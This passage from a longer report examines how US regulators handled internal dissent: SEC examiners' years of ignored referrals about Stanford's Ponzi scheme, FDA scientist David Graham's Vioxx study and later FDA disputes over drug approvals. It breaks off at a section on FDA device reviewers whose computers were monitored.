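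In October 2004 the examiners began a fourth examination solely to support another referral. This time they compared the bank's reported profits with market returns. The bank claimed to have earned 12.4 per cent in 2002 with at least 40 per cent of its portfolio in shares, but the share indices they checked had fallen by an average of 25.87 per cent that year. If the shares the bank held did no better, they reduced its overall return by about 10 percentage points (0.4 × 25.87). To make up that loss and still earn 12.4 per cent overall, the other 60 per cent of the portfolio, in bonds and other debt, would have had to return about 38 per cent, which the examiners rounded to 40.

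The bank had reported profits of 12 to 13 per cent in three consecutive years when markets fell, a record harder to explain by skill than beating an index for one year. Victoria Prescott, a lawyer attached to the examiners, asked the SEC's economists to turn the comparison into evidence. One told her he was very busy, and no analysis arrived. An official in the division that later absorbed the economists told the inspector general's investigators that the work should have been "very easy".

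The examiners were right. In a later opinion, the SEC described how depositors' money went to earlier investors, Stanford's lavish lifestyle, and bribes for the bank's auditor and its Antiguan regulator.

### Why enforcement did not act

The examiners made their first referral in September 1997. Enforcement opened a preliminary inquiry eight months later, probably because the US Customs Department had raised a separate suspicion of money laundering. Enforcement asked the firm to provide documents voluntarily, the firm refused to hand over many of them, and enforcement closed the inquiry in August 1998. Staff said the main reasons were that few of the known depositors were American and that the records were in Antigua. Hugh Wright, who ran enforcement at Fort Worth until that June, testified that "we all thought it was a Ponzi scheme" but that they had too few facts to get a formal order.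 The adviser team finished its 1998 examination while the inquiry was still open, and investigators found no evidence that enforcement ever read the team's report.

Spencer Barasch succeeded Wright. In December 2002 the examiners referred Stanford again, and enforcement told them that Texas's state securities regulator would handle the matter. One examiner wrote to colleagues, "I can't wait to see Texas execute a warrant in Antigua". That month the office also received a letter from a Mexican accountant whose elderly mother had all her savings in Stanford's CDs. An examiner drafted a reply, but nobody sent it because Barasch had decided to pass her letter to Texas. The inspector general at first found no sign that anyone had forwarded it. Three weeks later Kotz (2010), in *Report of Investigation, Case No. OIG-526*, told the SEC's chairman that the Texas regulator had since provided further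 information, so the earlier finding should be treated with caution.

In 2003 enforcement received two more warnings. A source from another Ponzi case listed its similarities to Stanford's companies, and an anonymous insider described "a massive Ponzi scheme". Enforcement chose to leave the matter to the examiners. In October 2004 Preuitt wrote to Wright, who now ran examinations, "Before I retire the Commission will be trying to explain why it did nothing."

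When Prescott presented the new findings at a meeting of regulators in March 2005, Barasch and the head of the office, Harold Degenhardt, told her they were not interested. The examiners held back the formal referral until Barasch was about to leave the SEC. Enforcement staff then opened a new inquiry within days but soon lost enthusiasm. In July, the official handling the case explained that if they closed it without asking the bank for documents and Stanford later collapsed, "we will look like fools". They sent the bank another voluntary request in August, although its lawyer had already said the bank would refuse.

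Enforcement then decided to close the case, and Preuitt appealed to the office's new managers. In November 2005 the new head of enforcement, Katherine Addleman, overruled her staff and kept the case open. The office took until October 2006 to obtain a formal order. In April 2008 it referred the matter to the Justice Department, which asked it to pause its investigation. The office resumed its work after the much larger Ponzi scheme of the New York financier Bernard Madoff collapsed that December.

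Enforcement faced real obstacles. Depositors still receiving interest had no complaint, and some resented the SEC's questions. American subpoenas had little force in Antigua, whose regulator was taking Stanford's bribes. But in 1998 the adviser examiners had found a way around most of these obstacles. A section 206 case needed only the Houston firm's own files and did not depend on whether the CDs were legally securities. Addleman never considered one because she did not know the firm was a registered adviser until investigators told her in January 2010. Jeffrey Cohen, the enforcement official who had wanted to close the case, testified that a section 206 claim would have been no easier to bring, but nobody tested this before 2009.

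### The pressure to count cases

The SEC Office of Inspector General (2010) concluded that the case's difficulty mattered partly because of how the SEC measured its offices. Degenhardt said headquarters "heavily judged" regional offices by the number of cases they brought. Fort Worth was the third-smallest office, but by his account it ranked in the top three for total cases from 1997 to 2005. He felt these figures made him "bullet proof" in his fights with Washington.

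Such a count gives a fraud worth billions the same weight as a routine filing offence. Walter Ricciardi, a former deputy director of enforcement, said, "if you brought an Enron, that's one." Removing 135 defunct companies from the register in a week for failing to file reports counted as 135. A lawyer who spent two years pursuing Stanford's bank through foreign courts would have added nothing to the count for most of that time, and might have lost. Wright testified that work unlikely to produce a number quickly "got pretty short shrift".

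Degenhardt and Barasch both said that senior officials at headquarters had also told them to bring fewer Ponzi cases and more accounting fraud cases. Any unusual case then had to pass several layers of review in Washington, which Preuitt called "a horrific miserable process". She did not think her enforcement colleagues were simply being stubborn.

Degenhardt and Barasch denied, with some evidence, that the office avoided difficult investigations. Preuitt herself credited Fort Worth with major accounting cases against the energy companies Dynegy and Shell, and with being one of the most aggressive offices on Ponzi schemes. She said those schemes were mostly small and already falling apart, a stage at which bank records are easy to get. The office could still do hard work despite its focus on case counts, but that focus worked against the Stanford case, which was uncertain and, until 2008,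 unlikely to embarrass anyone.

One examiner testified that, after Madoff, the staff expected to be "punished more for not doing something" than for trying and failing. The SEC sued Stanford within about ten weeks, relying partly on the same circumstantial evidence about returns and fees that the examiners had gathered years earlier. It also had new evidence from 2008, so the change in incentives was not the only reason for the suit.

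After leaving the SEC, Barasch asked its ethics office three times for permission to represent Stanford, and he did some work for Stanford in 2006 before the second refusal. The inspector general found that his conduct appeared to break the bar's professional rules and referred it to the bar authorities, but found no improper relationship behind the earlier decisions.

### What the delay cost

According to the inspector general's summary, the suspected fraud grew from $250 million to $1.5 billion between the first examination and the fourth. Those figures cover only clients of the Houston firm. Other figures in the same report cover the whole bank, so the table lists them separately to avoid exaggerating the growth.

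| Date | Stage of the case | Whole bank | Houston firm's clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | First examination | About $0.41 billion | $0.31 billion |
| End of 2001 | Last accounts before the 2002 referral | $1.1 billion | About $0.64 billion (2002 estimate) |
| October 2004 | Fourth examination | Not given | About $1.5 billion |
| 2005 | Addleman keeps the case open | $3.8 billion | Not given |
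| 2006 | Formal order | $5.0 billion | Not given |
| 2007 | Investigation continues | $6.7 billion | Not given |

The 1997 examiners recorded that the firm's clients held $306.7 million, or 75 per cent of the bank's deposits. The first figure for the whole bank, about $409 million, is calculated from those two numbers.

On these figures, the bank owed depositors about $6.3 billion more in 2007 than when the examiners first reported it. About $5.6 billion of that growth came after the accounts available for the 2002 referral. About $2.9 billion, nearly half of the total, came after 2005, when the examiners had already persuaded the office to investigate. The delay between that decision and the lawsuit may therefore have cost almost as much as the earlier refusals.

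These sums are a rough upper limit on the extra losses, because deposits can include interest that a bank has credited but never earned, and the court-appointed receiver collecting Stanford's assets could return part of the rest. An early lawsuit might not have stopped the growth, and a failed one might even have helped Stanford. An order against the Houston firm would have cut off its sales, but its clients held about 57 per cent of deposits in 2002, down from 75 per cent in 1997, and the bank could have gone on selling elsewhere.

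The evidence on how investors would have reacted to news of an SEC inquiry is mixed. At the inspector general's request, a victims' group surveyed people who had bought the CDs, and about 95 per cent of the 211 who replied said it would have affected their decision, though they were answering after losing their money. When enforcement staff sent questionnaires to investors in 2005, many were alarmed, but Stanford's salespeople told them the SEC had given the company "a clean bill of health". The claim was persuasive because the SEC had examined the firm repeatedly and sent only routine letters about deficiencies. One investor increased a holding by 150 per cent in late 2008, citing confidence in the SEC's audit. Examinations that led to no action may therefore have left some investors worse off than if the SEC had never examined the firm.

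### Preuitt's dispute over half-day examinations

Preuitt was punished over a separate dispute. Her disagreements with enforcement over Stanford were sometimes bitter, and in October 2005 Wright warned the acting head of the office that she was "scared" of Cohen's reactions. But she kept her post running the broker examinations and won the argument over Stanford. Degenhardt and Barasch had both left by the end of that year.

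In mid-2006 a new associate director took over examinations and, according to Preuitt, wanted the same emphasis on numbers that there had been in enforcement. In autumn 2007 the associate director proposed examinations in which staff would spend half a day interviewing a few senior people at a brokerage and review few or no documents. Preuitt and one of her supervisors, Joel Sauer, objected that the SEC already had filings and past examinations for every firm, and that the visits would take time from riskier targets. When local managers would not discuss the objections, Preuitt went to the examinations office at headquarters, which eventually stopped the plan.

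Preuitt then received a letter of reprimand for failing to support the associate director's "program initiatives" and for contacting headquarters. In June 2008, two months later, managers moved her to a job with few defined duties, under a regional director who, she said, sometimes avoided her for months. Sauer complained to the SEC's chairman about her treatment. The same managers, who had put him forward for an award a year earlier, reprimanded him and monitored him daily. He eventually left, and the broker programme had then lost two of its three supervisors.

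By Preuitt's account, the inspector general reported in September 2009 that the associate director and the regional director had retaliated against them both, and recommended considering discipline. In May 2011 she told Congress that the SEC had not visibly disciplined anyone or restored her to a comparable job.

Preuitt's testimony gives the managers' side only by repeating the reasons they stated. They wanted many more examinations, and the regional director agreed that short visits would produce them. A manager can reasonably choose to visit more firms for less time each, and can expect subordinates to comply. That would justify overruling Preuitt, but it is a poor reason to reprimand her for asking headquarters whether the plan broke headquarters guidelines. Her opinion that the visits were worthless looks like a policy disagreement, which the law does not protect. Her report of a breach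 of guidelines is closer to a protected disclosure, although it might have met the same objection that defeated Segarra.

Press and politicians often treated the two disputes as one. A news report by Hilzenrath (2011) described her as an employee who had fought for years to stop the scheme and "paid a heavy price" for protesting. *Neugebauer Opening Statement*, the chairman's remarks at the 2011 hearing, contrasted her demotion with the lack of any discipline over Stanford. The contrast is fair, but the reprimand came more than two years after she had won the argument over Stanford, so it cannot explain the inaction from 1997 to 2005.

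### Reforms and later results

The inspector general recommended that the enforcement division weigh the harm of doing nothing when it decides whether to sue, and give staff and offices credit for difficult cases. He also recommended that it work more closely with examiners and get help earlier from the SEC's economists and international lawyers. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, replied in *Statement From Chairman Schapiro on OIG Report 526* (2010) that much had already changed in the agency's leadership, procedures and culture since 2005.

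Enforcement director Robert Khuzami acknowledged in his statement to *The Stanford Ponzi Scheme* hearing (2011) that the report had identified "missed opportunities". Preuitt credited him with judging offices by the quality and difficulty of their cases as well as the number, but she thought managers still punished disagreement.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Registered Investment Adviser Examinations* (2022) concluded that the examinations division had become better at assessing risk and using its limited staff, but could improve some of its controls. A January 2023 evaluation, listed in the office's *Audit, Evaluation, and Other Reports*, found that enforcement investigations had become somewhat faster. Fort Worth's examiners, however, had identified the right firm in 1997 after only six days in Houston. A more direct test of the reforms would be how often enforcement now takes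 up complex referrals that may not produce a case for years.

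## The FDA drug safety scientist and Vioxx, and the rule that reviews be published

Like the SEC's examiners in Fort Worth, drug safety scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could find a danger but could not act on it. In 2004 the agency's Office of Drug Safety studied medicines already on sale, but the Office of New Drugs, which approved medicines, decided whether to add warnings to them later. A safety scientist therefore had to persuade the people who had approved a drug that it was more dangerous than they had thought.

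David Graham, a doctor and epidemiologist, had worked on drug safety at the FDA for 20 years. By his own count, he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs, 10 of which were taken off the market. His best-known dispute was over rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, in the hope that it would cause fewer stomach ulcers than older arthritis drugs.

In 2000 Merck reported the results of VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. The Vioxx patients had fewer stomach problems but five times as many heart attacks. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right, and it did not test the lower doses that most patients took. The FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the agency and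 Merck took another 14 months to change the label. The new text advised against long-term use of the high dose and appeared under "Precautions", a less prominent section than "Warnings".

### What Graham's team measured

Graham began a study with Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan with more than 6 million members, to find out whether the danger was real and whether it extended to ordinary doses. The *Lancet* published the results as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005).

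The team identified about 1.4 million people who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Among them it found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death. It matched each case with up to four people of the same age, sex and region who had had neither event by the date of that case, and checked which painkiller each person was taking on that date. It mainly compared Vioxx with its chief competitor, celecoxib (Celebrex).

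| Drug and daily dose | Cases | Controls | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 | 1.00 (baseline) | – |
| Vioxx, 25 mg or less | 58 | 188 | 1.47 | 0.99 to 2.17 |
| Vioxx, more than 25 mg | 10 | 8 | 3.58 | 1.27 to 10.11 |
| Vioxx, all doses | 68 | 196 | 1.59 | 1.10 to 2.32 |

The odds ratio compares the ratio of cases to controls for two drugs. High-dose Vioxx had 10 cases and 8 controls, a ratio of 1.25, while celecoxib had 126 cases and 491 controls, a ratio of about 0.26. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of nearly 5. Adjusting for differences in the patients' health reduced it to 3.58.

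That figure is based on only 18 people, so its confidence interval is wide. The health plan's records also lacked reliable information on smoking, family history and aspirin use. The team telephoned a sample of the controls and found no significant differences in these factors between users of the different painkillers, so the factors are unlikely to explain the result but can't be ruled out.

### The dispute over the conclusions

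Graham's poster for an August 2004 conference in Bordeaux concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose of Vioxx and patients should not use it. Graham (2004) says in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that this conclusion triggered "an explosive response" from the Office of New Drugs. The office's director suggested by email that he change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. A manager in Graham's own office recommended barring him from presenting the poster, and noted that Merck needed to know the results.

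Graham changed the wording and presented the poster. The Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), contains two accounts of why he changed it. Graham told senators that he had changed his conclusions "to a fair degree" because he believed the data would otherwise never "see the light of day". Sandra Kweder, the deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, wrote that he "chose to revise his conclusions voluntarily" after colleagues commented on the draft. Both accounts could be accurate, because a scientist who needs his managers' clearance to speak may revise his conclusions without being explicitly ordered to.

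The managers had scientific objections too. The poster gave too little detail about the study's design and statistical model for them to check it. The label already told doctors to limit the high dose to five days, and they thought the data did not justify saying that nobody should ever take it. The second objection is reasonable, since a study of current users provides little evidence about whether five days' treatment is worth the risk for a particular patient. The director's email is harder to defend, because the agency's plans for a warning had no bearing on what Graham's data showed.

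On 22 September managers from both offices met Graham. He said that one of them called the study "a scientific rumor" and that they spent an hour criticising him for not finishing his report. The FDA said it had asked for a draft within two weeks of the conference and that he had requested a deadline of 30 September, which he met. Merck withdrew Vioxx from sale worldwide that day, after its own trial found that patients on 25 mg a day had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo.

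The *Lancet* had accepted Graham's article, but managers had still not cleared it when he testified in November. He said the FDA had two conflicting policies on clearance, one of which let an author publish with a disclaimer. The article came out online in January 2005 with a correction. The team had removed 56 cases and 1,300 controls who did not meet its own entry rules, so at least some further checking had been worthwhile.

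### The campaign against Graham

At the hearing, Graham called Vioxx possibly "the single greatest drug safety catastrophe" in the country's history and said the FDA was incapable of preventing another. Nine days earlier, the acting commissioner, Lester Crawford, had asked Graham to consider helping improve the agency's drug safety programme. The night before the hearing, Crawford issued comments about Graham, and news reports said the agency was calling Graham "a maverick who did not follow Agency protocols". Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, said the comments appeared intended to intimidate a witness.

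A more serious allegation came from the Government Accountability Project, a group that defends whistleblowers, which Graham had asked for help in getting his study published. Its legal director, Thomas Devine, who later represented Kim Farrington, said anonymous callers had then accused Graham of bullying and possible scientific misconduct. Devine was "100 percent positive" that the callers were FDA managers, partly because of their telephone numbers. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Seeks Review by Government Watchdog* (2004) reprints a *Washington Post* article with his account and the agency's reply. The FDA said it had known nothing of the calls and respected its employees' right to take concerns to oversight groups. According to California Healthline's *Grassley Reiterates Warning About FDA Retaliation Against Safety Official*, FDA officials denied the allegations.

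Devine had dealt with the callers himself, but by the time he spoke publicly his group had taken Graham on as a client. He would not name the callers because they had approached his group as whistleblowers. If they sincerely believed the study was unsound, they had as much right to call as Graham did. Devine said they stopped calling when he pressed them for more evidence.

Grassley asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the calls. In 2006, he also asked him to look into whether a senior FDA official had suggested that Merck release its critique of Graham's work. MM+M reported that a Merck executive's handwritten notes of a meeting indicated the official had done so. A regulator may need to hear a company's objections to a study, but encouraging the company to publish them against one of the regulator's own scientists is much harder to justify.

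Graham also expected managers to move him to another job, and KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records* quotes him calling this "a reprisal". However, he stayed in drug safety and kept publishing studies for years. In February 2005 his supervisors told him he could not present another study of the same class of drugs to the FDA's advisers, but Crawford overruled them. The evidence that managers sidelined Graham is therefore stronger than the evidence that they punished him, and Grassley's attention may have protected him from worse treatment.

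### How the estimates have held up

Later research supports Graham's central finding. His own result for an ordinary dose had narrowly missed statistical significance, but Merck's placebo trial had already confirmed the danger at that level. In a 2017 *BMJ* paper, Michèle Bally and colleagues pooled data on nearly 447,000 people and estimated that Vioxx raised the odds of a heart attack by 58 per cent compared with taking no such painkiller. They also found that the risk from this group of drugs began within weeks, whereas Kweder had told the Senate that Merck's trial showed an increase starting after 18 months.

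The national toll is much less certain. In his study report, Graham estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths, using the risks found at Kaiser. In his testimony, he preferred a range of 88,000 to 139,000, based on Merck's trials. The method multiplies the years Americans spent on the drug by the normal rate of heart attacks and by the increase in risk. For example, if 1,000 similar people would normally have 7.9 heart attacks a year, doubling the risk adds 7.9 and a fivefold risk adds 31.6.

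His team assumed that Vioxx doubled the risk of heart attack at ordinary doses and multiplied it by five at high doses. High doses made up 17.6 per cent of prescriptions but would account for about 46 per cent of the extra cases, if prescriptions at each dose lasted equally long. Nearly half of the larger estimate therefore depends on VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen. Kweder objected that the figures were "not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model, and that deaths in VIGOR were equal in the two groups. She was right that nobody had counted these cases, but a model is the only practical way to estimate them, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other.

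Graham's presentation also made the toll sound worse than his data showed. He compared the extra cases to 500 to 900 airliners falling from the sky, while asking senators in his written testimony to ignore the difference in fatality rates between the two. He said 30 to 40 per cent of the victims had probably died, but in his own study 27 per cent of cases were fatal.

His argument about the standard of proof was better. He complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95 per cent certainty that it was not. That misdescribes a significance test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large if the drug were harmless, not the probability that the drug is harmful. But he was right that a result short of the threshold is not evidence of safety. His own figure for ordinary doses, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.17, was compatible with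 anything from no effect to a doubling of the risk.

When asked which other drugs needed a serious look, Graham named five, and Kweder denied that they were more worrying than other drugs. Two of them, the painkiller Bextra and the diet drug Meridia, later left the market over safety concerns. The cholesterol drug Crestor became one of the most widely used in its class. Isotretinoin, the ingredient of the acne drug Accutane, is still sold under strict controls. The asthma drug Serevent is also still sold, with restrictions on how doctors should use it. The FDA would have made mistakes if it had banned every drug Graham suspected, but it was also wrong to wait until it was pushed before studying his concerns.

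### Mosholder and the antidepressants

In early 2004 Andrew Mosholder, a colleague of Graham's, concluded from trial data that some antidepressants increased suicidal behaviour in children. He was due to present this finding to the FDA's advisers in February. According to a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2006), his supervisors disagreed with him, cancelled the presentation and gave him a script to read if anyone asked why he was not speaking.

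The managers argued that the drug companies had classified events inconsistently, so some of the "suicidal" acts might have been accidents. The managers had independent experts at Columbia University reclassify the events. This was sensible, but they could have done it without keeping Mosholder's analysis from advisers whose job was to weigh uncertain evidence. The new analysis broadly agreed with his. Across 24 trials, about 4 per cent of young patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent on placebo, and none killed themselves. The FDA ordered its strongest warning in October 2004, eight months after the meeting at which he should have spoken.

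That month, in notes of a meeting with the head of his office, Graham wrote that he, Mosholder and others felt managers had turned the clearance of reports into "a battleground". He added that these managers also wrote the scientists' performance evaluations. KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks* quotes the notes.

### The 2007 act

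The FDA announced a new dispute procedure shortly before the Vioxx hearing. Under it, a panel of staff and outside experts who had no part in the disputed decision would have 30 days to recommend a course of action to the head of the drug centre. In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress gave the agency power to order label changes and safety studies for drugs already approved, which would have helped during the 14 months of bargaining over the Vioxx label.

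Section 916 of the act, "Action package for approval" in U.S. Congress' *110th Congress Public Law 85*, requires the FDA to publish the file behind its decision within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. For other drugs, it must do so after three public requests. The file must include a summary review that notes disagreements within the review team and explains how officials resolved them. A director who disagrees with that summary must write a separate review. Under the act, a scientific review "shall not be altered by management or the reviewer once final".

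An internal FDA manual, *MAPP 6020.8* (2002), already included a rule almost identical to this last one, and an instruction for managers to record their disagreements separately. The act made the rule law and added a publication requirement, so that outsiders could see whether the agency had followed the rule.

The publication rule would not have protected the wording of Graham's poster, because it covers reviews of applications for approval and his study concerned a drug already on sale. It also applies only once a review is final, so a manager can still ask for changes to a draft, as Michael Silva did with Carmen Segarra's at the New York Fed. Another part of the act fits Graham's case better. If managers do not respond to an employee's scientific article within 30 days, the employee can treat it as cleared and submit it with a disclaimer.

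### Eteplirsen and aducanumab

Two approvals tested what publishing reviews could achieve. In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mainly affects boys, who lack the protein dystrophin. In one study of 12 patients, the average dystrophin level rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal over 48 weeks. The reviewers doubted that such a small increase would help anyone, and the main clinical study, which also had only 12 boys, had not convincingly shown a benefit.

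Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen. She judged the increase "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which is the legal test for accelerated approval, and also considered how severe the disease was. Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed the decision, refused and appealed. He called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo". The agency's dispute board, led by acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, shared his doubts about the evidence and criticised how early Woodcock had become involved. Commissioner Robert Califf nevertheless deferred to Woodcock's judgement, and the FDA approved the drug that September.

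The dispute process gave Unger a hearing but did not change the decision. The agency published the whole argument, including his appeal, and he kept his job. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018, and Sarepta missed the 2021 deadline for reporting a confirmatory trial, but American doctors continued to prescribe it.

The FDA's internal dispute over aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, followed a similar course. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but not in the other. The FDA's clinical reviewers favoured approval. Its statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, argued that the second trial contradicted the first, and the head of the statistics office supported him. None of the agency's outside advisers voted that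 the evidence was adequate. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on the ground that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains.

The published file contained Massie's objections, so insurers and doctors could read a detailed case against the drug from inside the agency that had approved it. This time, people outside the agency acted. Several large hospitals declined to give the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Massie's review was only one reason for these decisions. Three advisers had also resigned in protest, and the drug initially cost $56,000 a year.

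A published file can also be incomplete. A congressional inquiry reported in 2022 that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and that the agency had failed to document some of them properly. Section 916 preserves what reviewers write, so it does little to counter undocumented influence.

### The tobacco centre

In 2022 the OSC found that the dispute process at the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products had failed. A senior toxicologist objected to a 2019 memo on how to assess harmful ingredients in certain new tobacco products, saying it told scientists to set aside quantitative data in favour of something closer to "eyeballing it". Flaws in the process had effectively prevented the toxicologist and several colleagues from raising the objection inside the agency.

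According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Unclear Standards for Scientific Review and Stifling of Scientific Dissent*, the FDA convened independent experts after the office referred the complaint to it. The experts largely agreed with the toxicologist and made six recommendations. The FDA adopted most of them, rewrote its dispute procedure and made training mandatory for staff involved in scientific decisions. The toxicologist welcomed the changes but said scientists would still need courage to challenge a system that "discourages dissenting voices".

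Dissent changed the agency's practice in this case, unlike in the eteplirsen case. The toxicologist was challenging a general method, which the FDA could correct without reversing a decision that patients and a company were relying on. The OSC could also require the agency to investigate and respond, whereas Unger's appeal ended with the commissioner. The OSC did not announce any finding of retaliation.

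### Disputes since 2024

Members of both parties have complained about how the FDA treats dissent. In January 2024 the Republican leaders of a House committee wrote about this to Califf, then in his second term as commissioner. Serebrov (2024) suggested in *Handling of scientific dissent at US FDA under the microscope* that the problem may persist whichever party is in power.

Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, was on both sides of such disputes. In June 2024 he overruled his reviewers and widened the approval of Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although its main trial had missed its goal. The published approval file includes the reviewers' objections, which were mostly about whether the therapy worked. In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. That November the FDA restricted Elevidys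 to patients who can walk.

By then Marks had left, after health department officials told him in March 2025 to resign or be dismissed. He wrote in his resignation letter that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies" about vaccines. The department replied that Marks had no place at the FDA if he did not support Kennedy's efforts to restore scientific standards and promote "radical transparency". Unlike Graham, Marks was a manager with power to make decisions, and an administration can choose its senior officials. But if his account is accurate, he was removed for refusing to endorse a scientific claim, which goes well beyond a change of policy.

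His successor, Vinay Prasad, soon overruled staff in the opposite direction. Reviewers had supported approving Novavax's Covid vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over. In May 2025 the FDA limited approval to people over 65 and to younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. Prasad argued in a memo that Covid had become less dangerous and that the benefit to healthy younger people was uncertain. The agency released his memo along with the staff reviews, as the 2007 act intends, so readers could compare the two.

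In February 2026 the agency refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. The health news outlet STAT reported that Prasad had overruled career staff who advised reviewing it, including the head of the vaccines office. The FDA said that Moderna had ignored its advice to compare the vaccine with a stronger flu shot in older people. Moderna objected publicly, and about a week later the agency agreed to review a revised application.

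The FDA has also lost many of the people who might dissent. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

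The refusal to review Moderna's vaccine also exposed a gap in the 2007 act, which requires the FDA to publish its reviews only when it approves a drug. If managers reject a product that their reviewers wanted to approve, the public may never see the disagreement. In 2025 the FDA began to publish its rejection letters, which at least give the agency's official reasons, but by November 2026 it appeared to have paused the practice (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

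## The FDA device reviewers whose computers were monitored, 2007 to 2014

FDA managers delayed David Graham's article on Vioxx, and managers in another part of the agency later recorded what five dissenting scientists read and typed at work. The five worked in the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which decides whether scanners, implants and other medical devices can go on sale. Its reviewers first raised safety concerns inside the agency in 2007, according to *Whistleblowers Accuse FDA of Monitoring Correspondence to Congress About Medical Device Concerns* (Gaffney, 2012). By 2010 the argument had moved from the devices to who was leaking documents about them.

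### What the reviewers objected to

One disputed product was computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The software marks spots that could be cancer. A radiologist then looks at those spots again and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

A patient may have an unnecessary biopsy if the software marks harmless tissue, and a radiologist who trusts the software may miss a tumour it leaves unmarked. An FDA review of one product, iCAD's SecondLook, listed missed cancers, unnecessary biopsies or surgery, and extra radiation among the risks. Republican staff working for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley quoted the review in their joint report, *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2014).

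These risks depend on the radiologist as well as the program. Researchers have to compare radiologists working with and without the software to learn whether those who use it find more cancers or merely order more biopsies. A developer can run the software on old mammograms with known tumours, but that only measures how many tumours it marks.

The reviewers also thought managers were using the wrong approval route. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) describes the two main routes. In the faster one, called 510(k), a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be at least as safe and effective and raise no new questions about either. The stricter route, premarket approval,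 is for devices that sustain life or could present an unreasonable risk. According to one internal memorandum, managers were encouraging reviewers to use the faster route for devices so complex or novel that they needed extensive clinical trials. Reviewers also said that a supervisor had improperly forced them to alter their reviews of a breast imaging device.

The dispute over colon cancer screening was about the device's "intended use". In CT colonography, or virtual colonoscopy, a scanner takes X-rays from many angles and software assembles them into a view of the bowel. Doctors could already use CT scanners this way, but GE Healthcare wanted the FDA to clear its product for cancer screening. According to MassDevice, a trade publication, the objection was that screening the general population was a new use, which required premarket approval, and that too little data showed the benefits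 outweighed the risks. The distinction matters because a patient with symptoms has a lot to gain from a scan, while most people in a screening programme are healthy and are exposed to radiation without benefit.

Jeffrey Shuren, who took over the device centre in September 2009, gave the managers' side at a hearing in February 2014, which the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published under the same title as the staff report. He said there was good evidence for CT colonography, including a large federally funded study, and that many other FDA scientists disagreed with the complainants. Some radiologists also argued that the radiation dose was too low to threaten older patients. But the reviewers were evidently not alone in their doubts. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that Medicare was refusing to pay for the scan because it questioned both the scan's effectiveness and the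 rationale for exposing healthy people to radiation.

### Complaints to Congress and the new president

The reviewers wrote to the FDA's commissioner in May 2008. In October eight of them wrote to John Dingell, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, alleging that managers had broken the rules for reviewing devices. Canterbury, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), described the letter in her testimony for the 2014 hearing. In January 2009 nine employees signed a similar letter to President-elect Obama's transition team, and in April they wrote to him directly in *Letter to President Obama*, saying that managers had distorted scientific reviews and then retaliated against people who reported it.

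The health department's inspector general investigated the managers and cleared them of criminal conduct. POGO objected that investigators had looked only for crimes and ignored breaches of FDA regulations and non-criminal retaliation. In a letter to the deputy inspector general, POGO pointed out that three of the complainants had already left because their contracts had ended. The office reopened the case in 2010 but, according to POGO, didn't interview any of the ten whistleblowers. Shuren told Congress that the inspector general had twice found no retaliation. If POGO's description is right, those findings deserve less weight than he gave them.

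Shuren had also tried to calm the dispute by offering to move the whole radiological devices branch to another office with new managers, and he moved it when the complainants accepted. He said that within weeks they were making the same complaints about the new managers. He criticised them for never using the formal appeal process, which could have taken a scientific disagreement to him or the commissioner. His criticism is fair on procedure, but the complainants had already written to the previous commissioner and were largely dissatisfied with the result.

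### The leak and the surveillance

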